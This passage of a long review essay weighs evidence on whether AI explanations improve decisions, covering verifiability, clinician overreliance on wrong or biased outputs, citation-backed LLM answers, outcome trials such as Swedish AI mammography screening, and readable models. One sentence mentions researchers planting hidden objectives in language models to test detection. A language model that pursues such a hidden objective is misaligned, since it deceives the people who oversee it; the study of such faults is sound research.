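An older method screens the explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) uses an algorithm in place of the human reader and measures how well it does the task with each kind of explanation. The method could distinguish explanations that later helped people from ones that didn't, though its developers meant it to inform human trials, not replace them. Guo and colleagues object that an explanation's value in isolation can understate its potential value. A statement of how often the model is wrong gives a physician no information about a particular patient, but it might persuade the physician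 to rely on what they can see for themselves.

### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler theory, that explanations help with a decision to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding the path. If the drawn path hits a wall, the person learns less, since another path may exist.

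Most explanations in the research literature don't work like this. Highlighted words in a film review may show what the model relied on, but the review may still be negative overall. Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

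On this view, fidelity matters little for a single decision. An explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning can still prove that the answer is right, and a faithful one may be impossible to check. Fok and Weld limit the claim to individual decisions and think explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits. They also accept that some answers can't be verified because the outcome depends partly on chance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

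Guo and colleagues reply that verification matters only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the true state, and that the theory ignores how explanations, predictions and records are related. The biopsy example supports them. An explanation of a chest X-ray that helped physicians recognise the 70% group would raise their score, even though no such explanation can prove that a patient has the disease.

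Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Fok and Weld want people with the AI to beat both people alone and the AI alone, whereas Guo and colleagues ask whether the explanation improves people's decisions. Fok and Weld therefore count the fake-review study, which both papers discuss, as a failure because people with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues count it as a gain of 10 points. A hospital that can let the AI decide should probably use Fok and Weld's stricter standard, but if a physician has to decide anyway, an improvement in the physician's decisions is worth having.

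*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for verifiability. A reader sees a language model's answer with its written justification and judges whether the answer is right. The score averages the reader's accuracy over four equally weighted groups, formed by splitting the right answers and the wrong answers by whether a reader without the justification would have judged them correctly. A reader who accepted every answer would produce a score of 0.5, however accurate the model was. A contract could set a pass mark on this scale, but across seven language models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch.

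They also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of only four judgements in 152. For language models answering without time to reason, the justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The justifications helped the readers who couldn't work out the answer themselves, which fits the idea of subtracting what people already know. The best match between language models and students was only moderate (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which is a reason to be cautious about using Qwen3-14B as a substitute for human auditors.

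### Demands for useful interpretability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests the result. They also want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting, because researchers often compare interpretability tools only with each other.

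Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reach a similar view from experience at Google DeepMind. Their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately these reconstructed a model's activations. They came to doubt what this measure meant and learned more from concrete tasks. They had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. They now recommend choosing a task that stands in for the real goal, while warning that researchers can overfit to it. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a poor test.

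Some researchers disagree with this emphasis. David Bau, who studies neural networks, argues that curiosity should guide research because nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues cite his argument and accept it for exploratory work. Nanda and colleagues report disagreement within their own team. Bau's argument is a good defence of a research aim but not of a contract requirement, which applies to a product somebody is about to use.

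Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers need to pick a concrete task and also calculate the best possible score on it. Without that calculation, nobody can tell whether a poor result reflects a bad technique, a task with no room for improvement, or readers who were aiming at something other than the researchers' score.

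### Unknown scores, missing answers and rare harms

The calculation depends heavily on the utility function. This table changes only the score for not doing a biopsy:

| Score for no biopsy | Best blind score | Best informed score | Theoretical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
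| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

A supplier who could choose this score after seeing the data could make the requirement look essential or pointless. When the right scores are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every risk threshold at which the best action might change, and taking the lowest value. In the example the lowest value is zero, because the best action is always the same when the threshold is below 10% or above 70%. Most real data would probably also give a value close to zero. It would be more useful to include only the thresholds that physicians would defend. The full range is better for comparing two explanations, since one that does at least as well at every threshold is at least as useful for any decision about the same two states.

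The example's scores have a more basic safety problem because a missed disease scores the same as a healthy patient spared a biopsy. Both score 0.5, since nobody observes the disease without a biopsy. A hospital that based its scores on the harm it wanted to prevent would score a missed disease much lower. If a miss scores 0, an unnecessary biopsy 0.8 and a correct decision 1, the best choice without the records becomes to biopsy everyone, and the records then add 0.04 to the expected score.

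The calculation also requires knowing the true state in enough past cases. Hospitals usually have biopsy results only for patients a physician already suspected were ill. For hidden objectives in language models, researchers know the true state only where they planted the objective, so any difference between planted and natural faults affects the calculated value.

Images and long texts create another difficulty. No two X-rays are identical, so an ideal decision-maker who had memorised the data would appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on held-out data. But a physician who looks at the original image may see something that the grouping lost, and could do better than the estimated maximum. Physicians may also know things that aren't in the records. Guo and colleagues handle that by adding people's decisions to the information that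 the ideal decision-maker receives. A hospital should therefore be reluctant to drop a requirement when the estimated maximum is only slightly below the pass mark.

Rare harms are hard to value in this way because the method uses averages. Suppose that 2% of candidate pneumonia models are faulty, as in the earlier example, and that releasing a sound model scores 1 and holding any model back scores 0. Perfect knowledge of which models are faulty is then worth 0.02 per candidate if releasing a faulty model scores −1, and 0.80 if it scores −40. Experiments with readers cannot settle which penalty is right. An explanation could also raise the average score by helping reviewers clear sound models while making the few faulty ones harder to spot. A hospital that sets a pass mark for the average score would therefore still need the separate 5% limit on missed faults.

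## Do explanations improve the decisions people make?

An average score is also a poor guide when the danger is that someone accepts a wrong output. In an invented example, an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, physicians accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so 78% of their decisions are correct. With explanations, they accept 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 80.5%, but they also accept 50% more wrong answers.

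Experiments on explanations measure three outcomes: how good people's decisions are overall, how often people accept the AI's wrong answers, and how much they trust the AI. These outcomes can move in different directions. Only the second directly measures overreliance on the AI, and many studies don't report it.

### Decisions overall

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations, and one experiment can supply several. (Later papers sometimes confuse the two. Guo and colleagues, for example, describe the analysis as covering 370 studies.) The table compares people working with an AI against two baselines, with 95% intervals in brackets:

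| The AI gave | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with people or the AI alone, whichever was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 142 | +0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| No explanation | 228 | +0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The AI helped people, but explanations made no visible difference. This comparison is between experiments with different tasks and participants, so it could hide some explanations that worked well and others that did harm.

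Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, is more favourable. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This may be a real change, because a language model's explanation, unlike a heatmap, can contain facts that the reader doesn't know. But the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such differences as descriptive. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains, which can mean that disappointing results went unpublished. People with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, in the experiments that measured this.

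Randomised experiments give a cleaner comparison. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments where explanations helped, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

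The researchers therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from the US law school admission test, with about 100 people in each group after screening. On beer reviews, unaided people got 82% right. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, and people who also saw the words that supported the answer got 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three tasks. For the reviews, the researchers also tried passages that one of them had picked by hand, but these did not help significantly more than the AI's own highlights.

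Specialists may gain just as little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and some of it might reflect another look at the scan, since the map came last.

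### When the AI is wrong

Bansal and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, people did about 5% better with an explanation when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and may have learned to rely on it less.

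Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether it is safer to show people the whole model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, but the predictions were the same for everyone.

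The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the researchers showed people an apartment it would overprice, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

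People who saw the two-input model's weights were also the best at predicting its output. A supplier could therefore meet a requirement that people be able to predict a model's output (forward simulation) with a display that makes them worse at correcting the model's large errors.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before learning anything about the model, and seeing its weights no longer did harm. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, so physicians might behave differently.

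The closest medical test is a randomised study from 2022 and 2023, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which researchers gave clinicians a deliberately biased AI. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. Half of them also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

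| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased AI, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered almost two-thirds of the loss. Explanations may still help against a biased model, but the study shows that a hospital relying on explanations of this kind as its safeguard would probably have done worse than with no AI.

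### Written reasoning and citations

Language models can explain an answer in sentences, which a physician may find easier to check than a heatmap. The most direct trial had favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with a language model's output, given as a short answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. They collected 2,020 assessments.

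Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best. The comparison with the short answer matters most because it separates the benefit of the reasoning from the benefit of having an answer at all. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press report, step-by-step reasoning also led radiologists to rely on the AI more appropriately, whereas the list made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors already know that format well. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, also warns that short answers and bare lists can lead to misplaced confidence.

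AI systems can also support their answers by citing sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own.

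Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones, which looks like a good exchange. The results are less reassuring for the cases where the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Physician thought a citation supported the system's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
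| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Overall, physicians who started with the right answer gave it up in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. In 15 of those 17, they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

It was reasonable in a way for them to give weight to a supportive citation. On the questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. Because a supportive citation is usually a good sign, the wrong answers that have one are dangerous.

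However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign citations. A wrong answer that seems well supported may belong to a harder question, and physicians might have given up some of those 15 answers without seeing any sources. The numbers are also small. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes. With the same search tool, GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. But physicians might be no better at resisting the mistakes that remain.

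*AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

### Trust and satisfaction

People often find explanations useful even when the explanations don't improve their decisions. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI useful when it came with hand-picked highlights that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the law school questions. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

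*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split among 22 general practitioners, who each diagnosed 40 lung cases with a conversational AI. The explanations came as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text earned the most trust, decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the longest, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Every doctor saw explanations throughout, so the study can't show whether they helped.

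Explanations don't reliably increase trust either. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear, clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or lower it. Lower trust could be the right response to a bad model. People's stated trust may also differ from their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input model's weights said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the eight-input model's output, but they didn't follow the predictions more closely.

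### Where explanations have helped

Some of the favourable results come from studies in which the AI was always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the researchers tested only correct advice. Any display that made clinicians agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even a misleading one. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

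Explanations may also help by showing people where to look. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came with a mark on the part of the X-ray that had determined the prediction. Such a mark can let a non-specialist examine the spot without having to search for it.

Other results are more relevant to this hazard because they concern wrong advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, laypeople interpreted radiology reports. On tasks that both the AI and unaided people tended to get wrong, participants moved towards the right answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's wrong answer. The researchers think the explanations made participants reconsider their own judgement.

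*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which some of the advice given to clinicians was correct and some was incorrect. Explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the review also lists this experiment among three in which over-reliance or a related bias appeared, so the better score alone does not show that clinicians were rejecting incorrect advice.

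In the more convincing cases, people could check the explanation against something. Radiologists could compare a chain of reasoning with the image, and readers could compare highlighted words with the rest of a book review. The explanation also had to contain something that could look wrong. A doctor can check a sentence such as "the left lung is clear" in seconds, but a list of diagnoses gives them little to disagree with. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, though there are too few trials that include wrong advice to be confident about it.

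### Why people accept wrong answers anyway

One reason is that explanations can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. An explanation usually presents the case for a single answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a review that starts with praise and ends with criticism. If the AI highlights only the praise, a reader may stop before reaching the criticism.

They tried to fix this by also highlighting evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but those who doubted it still had to work out the right answer, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

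Checking also takes effort, so accepting the AI's answer unchecked can be sensible. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful check takes one minute, a physician spends an average of 20 minutes for each error found, even if the checks catch every error. In a busy emergency department, many physicians will stop checking, and a longer explanation could make this worse. The healthcare review found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

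Extra information can also hide the warning sign, as the weights seem to have done in the apartment experiments. And people may not understand the explanations they are shown. Jabbour, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, blamed this for the result of the biased-AI study, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

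Finally, the explanation may repeat what people already know, as Guo and colleagues' recalculation suggested for the beer reviews. For example, a neurosurgeon who has already found a tumour gains little from a map that highlights it.

These causes need different remedies. A short warning about unusual cases might help with distraction, and asking physicians for their own answer first might help with persuasion, but neither would make a familiar heatmap more informative. A supplier should therefore find out why its users accept wrong answers before redesigning the explanation.

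### Testing for wrong outputs accepted

A requirement for this hazard has to count wrong outputs that people accept. With invented pass marks, it could read:

> Clinicians who see the system's explanation shall accept its output in no more than 20% of cases where the output is wrong and in at least 90% of cases where it is right.

The second limit, like the earlier cap on false alarms, stops clinicians from passing by rejecting everything. A supplier could show with 95% confidence that the first limit is met if clinicians accepted the wrong output in at most 13 of 100 independent readings. Clinicians whose true acceptance rate is 10% would pass about 88% of the time. The supplier would need more readings if each clinician saw several wrong outputs, for the same reason as in the planted-fault test.

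A comparison group without explanations would show whether the explanation made the difference. If the explanation reduced acceptance of wrong outputs from 35% to 25%, the supplier would need about 260 independent readings of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. A third group could see sham explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this, in which clinicians received shuffled explanations for 10 cases without being told that they were shuffled.

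The choice of wrong outputs could decide the test's result. If they are as obvious as the AI's mistakes on book reviews, almost any explanation will seem to work. The test should include convincing errors, such as a wrong answer with a citation that appears to support it, and systematic ones, such as low risk scores for patients with asthma. Wrong outputs should also be fairly rare, so that clinicians are no more suspicious than they would be at work. For example, twenty clinicians could each read 50 cases, five of them with wrong outputs.

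Tests should also follow the order of events in real use. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians for their own answer first, which let them identify the right answers that physicians gave up because of the system. But the apartment experiments suggest that answering first can change how people respond to a model's errors. If the real product shows its output immediately, the test should too, and researchers can use a separate group without AI to estimate how often clinicians would have made the same mistakes anyway.

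A satisfaction survey could help the supplier find out why clinicians ignore an explanation, but a good rating shouldn't count towards passing. The hand-picked highlights in Bansal and colleagues' study would have done well in such a survey.

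## Could performance testing or a simpler model replace the requirement?

A hospital can measure results by counting the wrong outputs that clinicians accept, whether or not anyone understands the model. It could go further and stop requiring explanations, accepting any system whose users do well enough in a trial. Or it could refuse to buy any model too complex to understand without a separate explanation. Both options have serious defenders, and both groups have a low opinion of post-hoc explanations.

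### Judging a system by its results

One argument for outcome tests is that medicine already relies on them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had evidence that both drugs were effective. Some philosophers add that trusting plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Engineers understand the causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Medicine often can't meet that standard, so on this view it makes little sense to hold software to it.

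These philosophers also argue that the models in the asthma case correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake was to use those predictions to decide who needed care. They would allow a model only for the specific decision on which its developers have tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This rule would have kept the pneumonia models out of admission decisions. However, testing them for that use in a trial where doctors followed their advice would have put asthma patients at risk.

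Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how current explanation methods can fail when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. A method may be faithful for most patients and wrong for this one, and the doctor usually can't tell. They want developers to validate models rigorously instead, on data from the original source and from elsewhere, and they caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

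Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. For Shen, trusting a model means judging from evidence that it will probably fulfil a contract, which specifies the data it will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. Interpretability isn't necessary because anyone who can run the model at will can collect this evidence. It isn't sufficient because reading a complex program is no substitute for running it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also defend trust in black boxes.

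Shen's conclusion follows almost directly from this definition of trust and concerns what is possible in principle. Shen accepts that the testing may take enormous effort, and that understanding a model can help when data are scarce or nobody can state the contract precisely. Understanding is especially useful for finding reasons to distrust a model. If a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, it will probably fail on pictures without a spoon, and we can tell this without collecting such pictures. This concession is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's reason for wanting interpretability.

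An outcome test also has to include the people who will use the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. A hospital that looked only at the model's score would have expected a much larger improvement.

### The Swedish mammography trial

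A large trial in Sweden shows how an AI system can be accepted based on its outcomes. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total.

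The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. To pass, the AI-supported reading had to be no more than 20% worse than the standard on this measure. The results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from an earlier analysis, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*:

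| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The system passed because the upper end was below the limit of 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, since the 95% interval includes 1.

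The pass mark did not depend on explanations, but the radiologists did see something like one. For examinations with a score of 8 or more, the software marked suspicious areas and scored each from 1 to 98. According to Hernström and colleagues, the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on at the end of each reading. Radiologists could check the marks fairly easily, and they clearly didn't accept everything the software flagged. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores, about 1% of examinations, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

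The trial supports accepting a system without testing its explanations, but it doesn't show that a supplier could remove the explanations and get the same result, because no group saw the scores without the marks.

Even the number of interval cancers is a substitute for the outcome that matters most, deaths from breast cancer. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 are probably cancers that a later screening would have found or that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

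### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for models that people can read, so that the model is its own explanation. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules is about as accurate as COMPAS. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

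COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Anyone who read the three rules would notice that they leave it out too. A model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

It may seem surprising that three rules can match a much more complicated model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains it through an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. It contains every model *f* in a chosen class for which

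*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + *ε*,

where *L* is the error, *f** is the best model in the class and *ε* is the extra error that someone is willing to accept.

The set tends to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. If the best possible model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test patients has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a model that is right 99% of the time. Noise therefore makes good models harder to tell apart. It also makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so developers do better with a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform close to the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) makes this argument.

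A simple model is likely to be in the set because simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A wiggly curve often has a smoother curve close to it, and if every curve near the wiggly one predicts about equally well, so does the smoother one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a model provably exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a practical check, which is to train several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist.

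The same reasoning helps explain why it is hard to make post-hoc explanations both simple and accurate. A trained network's outputs lack the noise of real outcomes, so a simple model has to match all the variation in those outputs to copy the network accurately. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that explaining an already chosen model usually involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even where predicting the real outcomes does not.

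The argument is much weaker for images and language. If a photograph shows a chair, the right label is always "chair", so there is little noise to make simple models competitive. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields. A short list of rules about pixels is unlikely to find a tumour, though almost any method can read the handwritten digits in one standard dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* also describes image networks that compare cases and are as accurate as ordinary ones. A radiologist could look at the cases such a network uses for comparison, but would probably still have to trust its measure of similarity.

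Rudin's argument fits hospital records better, but simple models don't always perform best there either. In the ventilator study, the neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression. Rudin would probably call logistic regression too simple, because its risk score has to rise or fall steadily with age. A fairer comparison would be with a sum of curves, like the readable pneumonia model, or a carefully optimised decision tree.

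Two equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. If each is right about 90% of patients, they may disagree about as many as 20% of them, so choosing the readable model can change who gets treatment. A readable model also doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the apartment-price experiments showed.

Where the black box is more accurate, Shen considers it the more trustworthy choice. Some philosophers reply that a less accurate model could still help patients more if doctors used it better. A trial in which doctors use both models could test this by comparing patient outcomes.

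Rudin suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally good interpretable model exists. A contract could turn this into a test (the limit of ten rules is invented):

> The supplier shall deliver a black-box model only if it makes significantly fewer errors on new patients than the best model with at most ten rules.

If the two models' predictions differ for 10% of patients, the supplier would need about 2,000 new patients to have an 80% chance of showing a true advantage of 2 percentage points.

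A supplier might try to pass by searching badly for the simple model. The algorithm that produced the three arrest rules makes this harder. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

With *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The algorithm can prove that no other list does better by this formula, and on the Florida data it did so in less than a minute. The proof covers only the training data and this kind of model, so the hospital would still have to decide what else counts as readable. Rudin also offers a weaker version, in which suppliers must report how accurate interpretable models are, and buyers can judge whether the difference in accuracy is worth it.

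### Where outcome tests fall short

Rudin and Ghassemi et al. both doubt that post-hoc explanations protect patients, but they differ over how to guard against faults that testing has not revealed. Outcome tests give evidence about cases like those tested. If the model is readable, someone who reads it carefully can also find out what it would do with patients nobody has seen yet.

This difference matters most when harm is rare, because outcome tests require errors common enough to count. Sánchez describes an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease that met its targets in a trial of 900 people. The mammography trial was more than 100 times as large and still passed narrowly. If the 95% confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, a system exactly as good as two radiologists would have passed only about one time in four at the standard group's rate of interval cancers. An 80% chance of passing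 would have required about 540,000 women, and a harm ten times rarer would require more than five million.

Reading a model has an advantage here because a dangerous rule is visible however few patients it affects. That is how the 1990s team found the asthma rule. But nobody seems to have measured how often experts overlook such rules in a short model. The experiments that planted faults in black boxes did measure how often explanation tools worked, and most of the rates were too low to rely on. Someone who already suspects a particular fault can check for it by altering the relevant input and rerunning the model, without a large trial or an explanation.

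Conditions may also change after release. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update is probably an improvement, but a hospital that buys it assumes that the trial's result still applies. According to ecancer, the Swedish researchers want continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce such tools.

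Using a model in new hospitals can cause a larger drop in performance. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that scored only 0.63 on outside data, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The outside test revealed this weakness, but only after hospitals had started using the model.

An explanation might have given an earlier warning. Rudin discusses a network that picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Someone who knew this could predict trouble at a hospital with different equipment. Rudin thinks that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. But saliency maps can raise false alarms, as they did with the hospital tags on hand X-rays. There doesn't seem to be a study comparing an explanation requirement with local testing and monitoring, so any advantage is unproven.

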